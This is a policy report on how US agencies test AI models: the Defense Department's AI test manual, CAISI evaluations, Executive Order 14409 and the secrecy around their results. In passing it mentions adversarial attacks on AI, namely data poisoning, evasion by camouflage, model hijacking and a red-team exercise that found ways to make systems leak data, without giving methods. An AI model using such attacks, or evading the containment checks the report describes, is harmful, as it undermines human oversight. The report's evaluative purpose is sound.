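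Federal employees may not work on a matter that affects a company they are negotiating with for a job. The 2011 rule on contractor employees also treats job negotiations as a possible conflict, but it applies only to those who help with purchases. A sponsor could close this gap by requiring testers to report job talks with developers and removing them from tests of those developers' models. It could also pay testers to wait before joining a developer, though a strict waiting period might make it even harder to recruit people whom a developer could hire immediately.

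### When the agency can't judge the advice

The staff shortage that leads an agency to hire a center also makes it harder for the agency to check the center's work. In 2024, the NNSA had about 1,800 federal employees to oversee more than 55,000 contractor staff, according to GAO, or roughly 31 for each employee. By early 2026, it had about 1,755 employees and roughly 70,000 contractor staff, or about 40 for each employee.

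The NNSA's losses included nuclear engineers, who can judge a laboratory's technical work, and contract specialists, who help turn the agency's needs into enforceable terms. GAO says the agency began rebuilding its workforce in 2024, then halted workforce planning and restricted hiring in response to presidential directives in 2025. According to FEDmanager, NNSA's nonproliferation office had earlier reported that scientists were leaving because there were too few of them to handle the work. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude themselves, so the agency had some in-house knowledge of AI testing, but GAO's published figures don't show how much of it remains.

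GAO reported that the staff who remained at the Pentagon testing office after the 2025 cuts lost some of their secure workspace, and that this made classified oversight harder. Even a well-qualified official will have trouble challenging a classified analysis if they can't find an approved room to read it in.

An agency can check a center's work without matching its staff. Salaries for five people at the top of CAISI's pay range would total just under $1 million a year. These five could rerun a sample of the center's tests, ask why it left out a particular danger, and warn their superiors when the results didn't support the recommendation. The main difficulty would be recruiting five people with the right skills for less than two-thirds of the lowest salary on Anthropic's red team.

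## How the Defense Department tests the AI it buys and fields

A shortage of experts does less harm when an agency has a testing procedure its remaining staff can follow. The Defense Department has long had one for weapons, and in 2024 and 2025 it published rules and advice that extend that procedure to AI. Those documents mainly suit software that recognizes objects in images or sorts data into categories. They don't cover generative AI (the kind behind ChatGPT), which more than half of the department's personnel have now used at work.

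### From requirement to fielding

Suppose the Army wants software that finds enemy trucks in drone video. The table shows who would test it and draws mainly on the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the rules for operational testing of AI.

| Stage | Who does the work | What other offices do |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The program office, which will buy and manage the system | Testers check that they can test it |
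| Vendor evidence | The vendor | The program office obtains the data and model behind the vendor's results |
| Developmental testing | A government test team working with the program office | The under secretary for research and engineering approves the strategy for some of the largest programs |
| Operational testing | The Army's own test agency | The Pentagon testing office approves the plans of programs on its oversight list |
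| After fielding | The program manager monitors the system, and the test agency retests it | The Pentagon testing office keeps overseeing listed programs |

A requirement that software "reliably finds trucks" is too vague to test. A program office can test whether the software finds 95% of trucks from two kilometers away in light rain, if it can afford enough flights in the rain. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends involving testers early because a requirement can be testable in principle but impossible to test with the time and money available.

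Next the vendor presents its own results. A claim of 97% accuracy means little until the buyer knows which images the vendor tested the model on and whether the model was trained on them. Under the manual, testers therefore help write the contract to secure access to the training data, the model and the training methods. A program office that forgets to ask for these before signing may have to pay for them later or do without.

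The department's Chief Digital and AI Office, now called the Super Intelligence Office, issues guidance and shares testing tools. Under the manual, the office doesn't run the operational test of an Army drone.

FFRDCs supply methods and analysts to the offices that do the testing, and the manual doesn't give them a stage of their own either. At the requirement stage, *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that the Air Force's guide to buying AI uses a MITRE worksheet for defining a problem before looking for a product. In developmental testing, testers can use MITRE's trustworthiness score. In operational testing, the Pentagon testing office relies on the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose work the 2025 cuts interrupted. The centers' influence is therefore greatest in test design.

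### What the manual and the guidebook demand

Testers can't assume that a model that learned from examples will work in conditions similar to those in which it passed a test. It may detect a truck at noon and at two o'clock but miss it at one because of a shadow. The guidebook says it is hard to generalize from any particular test for several reasons, including the model's sensitivity to small changes in the input and its dependence on the training data.

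Its remedies include testing throughout development and using formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about how software behaves. A proof might show that the drone's software never commands it to leave a fixed area, but it couldn't show that the software recognizes every truck, because nobody can write a mathematical definition of what a truck looks like.

The manual's most important safeguard is to keep some of the test data away from the developer. It distinguishes four sets of data.

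| Data set | Purpose | Can the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes |
| Validation | Checking how well it learns and adjusting its settings | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the trained model's strengths and limits | Yes |
| Independent test | Judging how it will perform in operations | No |

The independent set can't share any examples with the other three. It must reflect real operations and include faulty inputs, such as video from a damaged camera, and examples unlike those in training, such as trucks under camouflage nets. A "trusted agent" helps maintain the test data, and the program manager and the testers set up that agent together. This is a weak point in the safeguard because the office whose system is being tested has a say in who helps maintain the test data.

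Testers also have to measure how people perform with the software. If it mislabels 10 out of 100 vehicles, operators who watch it closely might catch 8 of the errors, while operators who trust it too much might catch only 2. The software's score is the same in both cases, but the second group misses four times as many errors. Under the manual, testers check whether users can predict what the system will do and notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and they may also measure operators' mental and physical strain.

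Robustness testing must include two kinds of deliberate attack. An enemy might tamper with the training data, which the manual calls data poisoning, or paint a truck in a pattern that the software doesn't recognize, which is a form of evasion.

Finally, the program manager must set criteria for retesting the system once it is in use, for example when the Army replaces the drone's camera. Test organizations must support monitoring that can detect changes in incoming data, and ways to switch the system off or go back to an earlier version.

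All of this suits the truck finder, because each image has a correct answer. The manual states that it doesn't apply to generative AI and will be updated when test procedures for such systems mature. The guidebook also leaves the subject to later releases. One practical reason for the delay is that summaries are harder to score than image labels, as MITRE's aviation benchmark showed. Another is that a commercial developer is unlikely to hand over the training data for its best model, which makes it hard to prove that the data didn't include the test material.

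Both documents still appear to be in force, and Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, treated the manual as current policy in April 2026. The guidebook is only advice, while the manual is binding. However, the manual requires testers to apply ethical principles from the department's earlier policy on responsible AI, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with a new strategy. Some of the manual's requirements may therefore change, or program offices may already be giving them less weight.

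### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the Army wants 95% confidence that the truck finder fails on fewer than 1% of flights. If the true failure rate is p and the flights are independent of one another, the chance of n flights in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers need enough flights that a system with a 1% failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of getting through them all:

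0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So they need 299 flights without a failure. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a quick approximation of 300. If the system fails once, they need 473 flights in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim. Thirty clean flights, the number in the earlier example of a study for the testing office, would show only that the failure rate is below about 10%. A requirement of one failure in 100,000 flights would take about 300,000 clean flights, more than any program could afford to fly.

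The flights also have to be independent. If testers saved money by taking 300 images from ten flights, the weather and light on each flight could affect all its images in the same way. The test could then provide little more evidence than ten trials. Ten trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 26%.

The result also depends on the conditions. Suppose the software fails on 0.2% of clear flights and 8% of foggy ones, and a tenth of the test flights are foggy. The overall failure rate is 0.98%, just inside the limit. If the Army then sends the drone somewhere half the flights are foggy, the same software fails on 4.1% of flights.

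A model update undermines the result more directly, because the 299 flights tested a different model. Testers might run a quick check of 30 flights on the new version, but it would still have a 40% chance of passing if the update had raised the failure rate to 3%. A cheaper and better check is to run all the recorded video through both versions and examine every case where their outputs differ. The manual calls for automating as much of this kind of testing as possible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes making benchmarks a formal part of the department's testing, partly to find high-risk behavior before deployment. Neither replayed video nor benchmarks show how operators will react to the new version, so some flights would still be necessary.

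The military services don't agree on how much evidence is enough. According to Courtney, each service's testers set their own sample sizes and decide which statistical methods and attack scenarios to accept. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts failures in aircraft engines, and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers wouldn't have to read the Air Force's results. Repeating the test can be useful because the model may perform differently on ships, but different standards also let a vendor take its product first to the service that requires the least evidence.

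### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth signed the new AI strategy on January 9, 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026) tells the AI office to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The department argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

A reasonable case for the deadline is that keeping an old model for six months while testers write a report also does harm if the new one makes fewer mistakes. But a vendor that releases a model every few months would keep making the department's test results out of date, and the strategy doesn't specify how much testing a model needs before the 30 days run out.

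The deadline is also far shorter than the department's usual security reviews. Before software can run on a military network, an official must authorize it, and Courtney reports that this routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services studied. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on February 9 that ChatGPT would join the department's main AI platform. ChatGPT arrived 203 days later, on August 31. Part of that time went into building a secure environment that later versions can reuse, so updates should be faster than the first installation. Even so, cutting the process from several months to 30 days would probably mean dropping some checks as well as speeding up others.

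Under the strategy, the under secretary for research and engineering must hold a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Federal law requires operational testing of major weapons, so the board can't waive that. Manual 5000.101 is department policy, so the board could presumably waive its rule on keeping test data from the developer. The under secretary, Emil Michael, would then be waiving a test rule while also overseeing developmental testing. The strategy doesn't require the board to publish its waivers.

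It is unclear whether Hegseth sees testing itself as an obstacle. The strategy calls for eliminating "blockers to" activities that include data sharing, hiring, and test and evaluation. Read literally, this means making testing easier. But the same sentence ends with a complaint about policies that "inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding," which suggests that Hegseth had some test requirements in mind. Courtney treats the board as a way to deal with obstacles one at a time after they arise, and would prefer a permanent certification route that lets one service accept a model another has tested.

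### What Congress required

The 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law on defense policy, was enacted three weeks before Hegseth signed the strategy and set out a slower plan. Its main testing provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (U.S. Congress, 2025), orders the department to set up a team to write a single framework for assessing all its AI models. Other sections cover AI security and sandboxes (isolated environments where staff can try out AI).

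| Deadline | What the department must do |
|---|---|
| April 1, 2026 | Set up a steering committee on advanced AI and a task force on sandboxes |
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the team for assessing AI models |
| Mid-June 2026 | Adopt a security policy for AI |
| August 31, 2026 | Report to Congress on AI security |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
| January 1, 2028 | Finish assessing every major AI system |

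The framework must include performance standards, test procedures and a way to use other agencies' assessments. The department could then accept a test by CAISI, for example, and spend its own testers' time on military uses that CAISI doesn't cover.

Congress put the Chief Digital and AI Officer in charge of the team. The law lists the offices that must be represented on the team, and the Pentagon testing office isn't one of them, although the secretary can add others. So the department's most independent testers may have no part in writing the standard.

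In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) criticize the plan's vague terms and its slow pace in a field where developers release new models many times a year. They also question the definition of a major AI system, which must have at least 500 users a year. A powerful system that 40 planners use to choose targets wouldn't qualify, even though its mistakes might matter far more than those of a chatbot that helps thousands of people with travel forms. The law doesn't clearly say how the department should assess smaller systems.

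Little is known about whether the department is meeting the deadlines. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June 2026 that the steering committee existed, and there appears to be no public sign of the assessment team either. The department must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each step of the team's work, but it doesn't have to tell the public.

Another section, 1061, is stricter about autonomous weapons. If the department waives its review policy for one, it must tell Congress within 30 days and give an unclassified reason. Congress could require the same notice when the Barrier Removal Board waives a test requirement.

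### Commercial models on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. It added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, originally from xAI, on August 31, 2026. By September, 1.7 million people had used the platform and about 500,000 were using it nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). Before the second Trump administration, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI.

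The department tested the platform's security. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quotes an unnamed former defense official who called preparing a model "arduous." The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs military networks, builds a separate environment for the model. The National Security Agency then looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out.

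*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three products passed at Impact Level 5, a cloud-security standard for sensitive but unclassified information. Passing gives users some assurance that a foreign government won't read their documents, but none that the model's answers are correct or that the regulations it cites exist.

The Department of War's announcement of the ChatGPT launch mentions no test of accuracy or safety. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that when Gemini arrived, the department and Google said linking it to Google Search would make its answers reliable and greatly reduce the risk of invented facts. No published error rate appears to support this claim, though the department may have run accuracy or safety tests privately.

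In December 2024, a task force of the Department of Defense (2024) listed "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the problems that should restrict where the department deployed generative AI. The task force said leaders should use the technology only where it was well suited to the job.

OpenAI and department officials told Nextgov that they don't want the models on GenAI.mil used in combat, which limits the harm a wrong answer can do. But in May 2026 the department's AI chief told Congress that agents on the platform were giving real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). An officer who relied on a wrong answer about which buildings are protected could make a grave mistake, even if the chatbot isn't part of a weapon.

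The department's main evidence that the platform works is how much people use it and how much time they save. An Army corps used it to write a complete exercise order in six weeks with nine writers, a job that traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months, according to Military Times (2026). The article does not compare the order's quality with that of earlier ones. Usage figures are harder to interpret. The Navy ordered its commands to switch to GenAI.mil by April 30, so people may use it every day because it is good or because they have no approved alternative. The January strategy still makes usage and effect on the mission the main basis for deciding which AI projects get more money.

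### Replacing models on classified networks

The department also uses commercial models for secret work, including in Maven, a system that helps commanders find and choose targets. More than 50,000 people were using Maven by May 2026. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran.

During the dispute with Anthropic, the department replaced Claude on these networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department had moved about 90% of its classified systems to other companies' models by September 2026 and had finished switching Maven months earlier. Replacing one company's model with another's is a bigger change than an update, and for the truck finder it would make the earlier test results nearly useless.

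Asked about the change, Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either. This feedback comes from people doing the job, but users can like a model that gives confident wrong answers, and a faster answer doesn't help if the target is wrong. Michael didn't describe any test that compared the models' errors. Classified tests may exist, and the department has good reason not to reveal how often its targeting software fails.

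Maven also uses image-recognition models, which Manual 5000.101 covers. A language model in the same system would be exempt, so testers could be required to check whether Maven correctly recognizes a missile launcher but not whether it correctly summarizes reports about that launcher. However, the manual requires testers to examine how an AI model works with the rest of a system, so a careful tester could still check how the two models work together.

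The department plans to put more frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. Congress has asked for risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI in the intelligence agencies, according to Lawfare, and some of those agencies belong to the department. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 tells the department to arrange joint red-team exercises with willing AI companies, Mondaq reports. Because participation is voluntary, the exercises won't necessarily cover every model that the department puts on a classified network.

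### The case for testing its own AI

Stanley points to the department's operational data and its ability to try systems in live environments, which no outside tester can easily obtain. For example, engineers on Project Maven, which began in 2017, expected software that spotted objects in drone video to relieve tired analysts. The software did spot objects, but the engineers learned by working beside the analysts that better detection alone didn't help enough, because the analysts were working with slides and eight disconnected screens. A laboratory that measured only how accurately the software labeled images would have missed this.

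The department can also call on many expert users. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts took part in its red teaming of chatbots for military medicine, according to DistilINFO's *Essential DoD GenAI Testing Breakthrough Revealed*. They compared three models on summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice. An FFRDC would have struggled to find as many people who knew how military doctors write their notes.

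Testing with the department's own users is also fast. The January strategy calls for feedback from operators within days after they receive a new system. Users can report a fault on the first day, while an outside tester may still be waiting for network access.

### The case against the buyer grading its own purchase

The AI office has too many roles to be a convincing judge. It runs GenAI.mil, negotiates with the vendors, issues the department's guidance on testing AI and leads the team that will write the assessment framework. The January strategy requires it to report each month on how quickly its main projects deploy AI, so an official there who held back a popular model for two months of tests would make the office's figures worse.

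Stanley's testimony shows how this can affect what Congress hears. Stanley gives numbers of users, agents and targets, and says that targeting which took days now takes seconds, but gives no error rates or test results. Stanley says of the AI in use against Iran, "The question now is not whether it works." The number of targets struck shows how much the system was used, but not how many of those targets were the right ones.

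User feedback can also be lost when leaders are enthusiastic about AI. One official, who would say so only anonymously, told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil couldn't connect to an email inbox. Another official refuses to see staff whose work hasn't been through AI at least once. People who work for such a boss may be slow to report that AI made their work worse.

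Khlaaf, the critic at the AI Now Institute, notes that some experimental and research contracts might not require testing or a risk assessment. She argues that the Defense Department's projects with frontier AI companies need both, because their stated purpose is to address critical national security problems.

The manual already offers a compromise for ordinary AI, in which the program office supplies the users and realistic conditions while a separate test agency holds data the developer never sees. The department could do something similar for language models without missing its 30-day deadline. Suppose an Army test agency kept 300 secret intelligence reports and had each new model summarize them. If an expert needed 20 minutes to check each summary, checking them all would take 100 hours, or less than a week for three people. Repeating this for 12 new models a year would take 1,200 hours,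 about two-thirds of one FFRDC staff-year.

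## Secret results and public trust

If an Army test agency had language models summarize secret intelligence reports, it would have to keep the reports secret but would have much less reason to withhold the models' scores. If one model left out an important fact in 4% of its summaries and another in 12%, publishing those figures would reveal no intelligence, and any agency choosing between the models could use them. The government often withholds such scores anyway, and in 2026 it also withheld unclassified rules and reports.

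### What secrecy adds to a test and what it removes

Secrecy lets testers use knowledge they couldn't use in the open, as the NNSA does when it judges answers about nuclear weapons. It also improves their access to models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and CAISI has tested leading models that were still unreleased. A company would be less willing to hand over such a model if the results might reach its competitors before launch.

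Delaying publication can also be sensible. If testers find a way to make a model write working attack software, the developer needs time to fix the fault before attackers read about it.

As with the NNSA's tests, secrecy keeps outsiders from repeating the work or finding mistakes in it. It also removes public pressure, because a developer with a bad result has to satisfy only the officials who know about it. A published result would also reach reporters, Congress and the developer's customers.

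Publishing only some results creates a different problem, because readers learn little from them without knowing how the agency chose them. Suppose an agency has completed 40 evaluations, half of them favorable, and publishes five. If it picked the five at random, there would be about a 2% chance that all of them were favorable, but if officials chose them, all five could easily be favorable. Medical journals address this by requiring researchers to register clinical trials before they start, so that readers can see which trials never produced a paper. An AI testing agency could similarly publish a list of the models it had tested and the dangers it had tested for, even if it kept the results secret.

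### CAISI's agreements and Executive Order 14409

CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing before and after a model's release, including in classified settings. NIST described the interagency TRAINS taskforce as giving regular feedback, which suggests the group was still active that spring.

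NIST announced in May that CAISI had "completed" more than 40 evaluations, though some accounts have described them as published. The original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders therefore had no assurance of seeing any results even before the government tightened its policy.

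Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models," after consulting the national cyber director and other officials.

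The order also set up a voluntary framework, under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners," which the government helps to choose. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rules out using this section of the order to create a mandatory license. It provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but doesn't require a public report.

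The government has good reasons to keep such a benchmark secret. The NSA knows attack methods that it can't reveal, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could adjust its model to score just below it. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy forum, argues that a government benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold is a sound basis for reviewing models, but that the administration weakened it by refusing to make the review binding.

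Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that any trigger for review, public or classified, should come with ways to detect important changes made after a model's initial training. A model that falls below the threshold for review in June might exceed it in August after further training, and outsiders can't tell whether the NSA would test it again.

The public also cannot tell how well the testers do their work. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and that the NSA went through a political purge of its leadership in 2025. Such an agency could restore some confidence by publishing good work, but keeping test results secret gives it little opportunity to do so.

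### The halt in CAISI's reports

A week after the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, a comment that doesn't address the reported pause.

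Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on June 30 in a letter asking Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd argued in the letter that open findings help other researchers and the companies that build models and benchmarks. He also pointed out that CAISI's published work had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Budd supported the NSA's role and wanted the two agencies to work together.

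CAISI published again in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The report is dated July 8 but quotes a stock-market value from July 17, so CAISI was apparently still editing it more than a week later. On July 23, CAISI released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a study of another Chinese model conducted jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute.

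Publishing results lets outsiders notice discrepancies, as these reports show. Both include results from ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to build attacks from 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scores 21.4% in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint study. The difference is small and may come from a change in the setup, but any reader can ask for an explanation, whereas nobody outside the government could notice a similar discrepancy between two runs of the NSA's classified benchmark.

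The choice of models is less reassuring, because both reports concern Chinese developers and CAISI appears to have published no report devoted to an American model since the order. When CAISI published its earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was "clear that American AI dominates," according to NIST. The findings may still be accurate. The GLM-5.2 report is fairly balanced, since it calls the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and finds it more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models. But careful reports can give a misleading picture if officials release mainly those that suit their message.

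The July reports may mean that the pause had ended, that officials made exceptions, or that the pause never covered Chinese models. As of early December 2026, the administration doesn't appear to have said publicly which is true. Some information about American models has come out in the DualChem results that Scale AI published that autumn.

Officials had held back unwelcome findings before. In October 2024, NIST and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence had a few dozen researchers red-team a language model and other AI systems at a security conference in Virginia. WIRED reported in August 2025 that the researchers found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by leaking personal data, and exposed shortcomings in a NIST standard for testing AI. NIST never published the study. Anonymous sources told WIRED that people feared the study would clash with the incoming Trump administration.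 The researchers had worked at a conference, not in a secure facility, so secrecy did not improve the test, and companies that relied on the standard could have used the findings.

### A framework that is neither classified nor public

On August 3, a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff reviewed the final version with companies the next day. The White House did not plan to publish it and would give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

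The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. Asked about this, the official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone." That seems legally correct, because the order doesn't require publication. But the framework is supposed to cover matters such as how the government protects a company's trade secrets and chooses trusted partners, and publishing such rules would help an attacker very little.

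Companies outside the process have the most to lose from secret rules. A start-up developing a model that might be covered can't tell how long to allow for the review or what protection its code would get if it can't read the rules. A rival that knows the rules can plan its launch around them, and a trusted partner with early access can start building products first. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that critics warn the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

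The framework drew criticism from both the right and the left. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that the public won't learn the criteria, the companies covered, the trusted partners or the reasoning behind any result. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary in name only. The Brennan Center had already predicted that companies would fear legal and financial retaliation if they released a model without government approval. If the framework is in effect mandatory, the secrecy is more serious, because companies would have to obey rules that most people can't read.

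Secrecy also limits criticism from inside the companies. According to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, most staff at AI laboratories don't have security clearances. An engineer without a clearance can't examine the classified parts of the government's test, even if they know the model well and might spot a flaw.

In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). The public therefore couldn't tell whether a particular model had been tested, or how it had performed. The White House's testing framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

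The nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, and by mid-September it had received 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. The pages did show that Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were involved in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, argued that secret criteria invite corruption and lead to mistakes that openness could prevent.

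The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on October 13 that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework apparently remained unpublished in early December 2026, four months after the White House completed it.

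### Twenty-five years of Pentagon test reports

On July 30, 2026, the Pentagon testing office removed from its website the links to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. Viewing the office's list of the programs it oversees now requires a Defense Department identity card, according to POGO, a nonprofit that investigates government waste and misconduct.

The department called the removal a "proactive measure" to strengthen operational security. According to Defense News, an official told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of the US military's weaknesses. The concern has some basis, because an AI system could read every report in a few minutes and list the faults that recur in, say, a family of radars, even if no single report reveals much.

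Removing the links does little to prevent that, however. Foreign governments had 25 years to copy the reports. On August 17, many of the files were still on the department's website, where anyone could reach them with the address or a search engine, and POGO has since collected them in a public archive. The missing links probably hinder ordinary voters more than foreign intelligence services.

The legal objection is even stronger. One law requires the office to send Congress an annual report that is unclassified and needs no restrictions on its distribution. Another requires the department to post on a public website any report it must by law send to Congress. POGO concludes that the removal appears to violate federal law. Congress had already weighed openness against security when it wrote these requirements, and the department hasn't publicly identified an exception that would let it decide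 differently. Warren and Norcross, who had also protested the cuts to the office, asked the department to answer their questions by August 26.

The reports matter because the services have an interest in presenting their weapons favorably. In 1986, Congress made the office responsible for testing weapons with live ammunition after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armored vehicle, according to Defense News. The annual reports are also an obvious place to tell the public about faults in weapons that use AI. If future reports are available only to people with a department card, Congress may still learn of a fault, but outside engineers won't be able to judge whether the test was good enough to find other faults.

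### Which remedies have worked

The most successful recent remedy has been to publish a test's method and scores but keep its questions secret. The GLM-5.2 report describes each benchmark, the settings and the margins of error, but CAISI hasn't released the questions in PortBench, its own test, in which a model has to rewrite a software tool in another programming language. The table compares PortBench scores with scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test of fixing software bugs.

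| Model | Developer | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (secret questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 89.6% | 80.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 73.6% | 43.8% |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 percentage points on the public test and by 36 points on the secret one. GLM-5.2 may have been trained on the public problems or similar ones. But the two tests also measure different skills, and Opus 4.8 drops 26 points from the public test to the secret one, so such training probably doesn't fully explain the wider gap.

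The secret questions also let CAISI check the developer's claims. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's capability roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI tested the model on a benchmark of its own that it considered uncontaminated, and found the model significantly less capable than the older Opus 4.6. Readers can see how the test worked, but not the questions.

NIST is extending this approach. In August 2026 it launched a program that tests models on hidden data in a secure environment, starting with image analysis in three fields, including quantum science (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). An FFRDC could do the same with classified questions if its sponsor let it publish the scores.

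A public summary with a classified annex would also suit tests whose methods are secret. The closest precedent is the Pentagon testing office's annual reports, which for 25 years described weapons' faults to the public without releasing classified details. That arrangement worked, and Congress used the reports when deciding what to fund. But the events of July 2026 show that a department can easily make such reports hard to find, even when the law requires it to publish them.

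The NSA could issue a similar summary for each model, giving its name, the date of the test and whether the agency designated it as covered. CAISI's July report already ranks American models by their hacking ability, with Mythos Preview scoring 57.2% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scoring 40.7%, so the government evidently doesn't consider all such information too dangerous to publish. That weakens an objection officials might raise, that the NSA's summaries would tell attackers which models to seek out.

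A second cleared team can find technical mistakes without making anything public, provided it writes its own questions. If it reuses the first team's, it will miss whatever they leave out. The joint study of Kimi K3 is the best public example of two governments' testers cooperating. The testers found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. But the two teams published only a joint evaluation, so it doesn't show whether one would have caught the other's errors. The executive order doesn't require a second team to check the NSA's results, but the Federation of American Scientists has proposed giving FFRDCs that job.

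Inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within, can read classified files and publish an unclassified account of what they find. For example, the Defense Department's inspector general examined Dennis Blair's conflict of interest at the Institute for Defense Analyses in 2006. An inspector general could check whether officials had hidden a bad result, but would need technical help to judge whether a test was sound. Inspectors general are also vulnerable to political pressure. Trump dismissed those of the Defense and Energy departments, among others, in January 2025. No inspector general appears to have published a review of the government's classified AI tests.

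Members of Congress can ask for classified briefings, but they can't repeat what they hear, and few have the staff to judge a cyber benchmark. They may also be told little. Senator Budd's letter refers to "reports" saying that CAISI had stopped publishing, which suggests that he learned of the halt from the press.

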